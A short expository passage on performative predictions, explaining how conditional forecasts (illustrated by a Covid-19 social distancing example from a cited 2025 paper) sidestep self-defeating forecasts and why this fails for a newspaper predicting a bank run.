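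A forecaster can sometimes leave the moral judgement to someone else by making conditional forecasts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a Covid-19 example in which a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the infections and a low one allows them, so no single forecast is accurate. But the forecaster can say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it. Both statements are true whatever the government does, and the government decides which outcome it prefers. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision it is conditional on. The newspaper can't do the same for the bank, because its forecast affects the decisions of thousands of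 depositors, and those decisions together make up the run it is trying to forecast.
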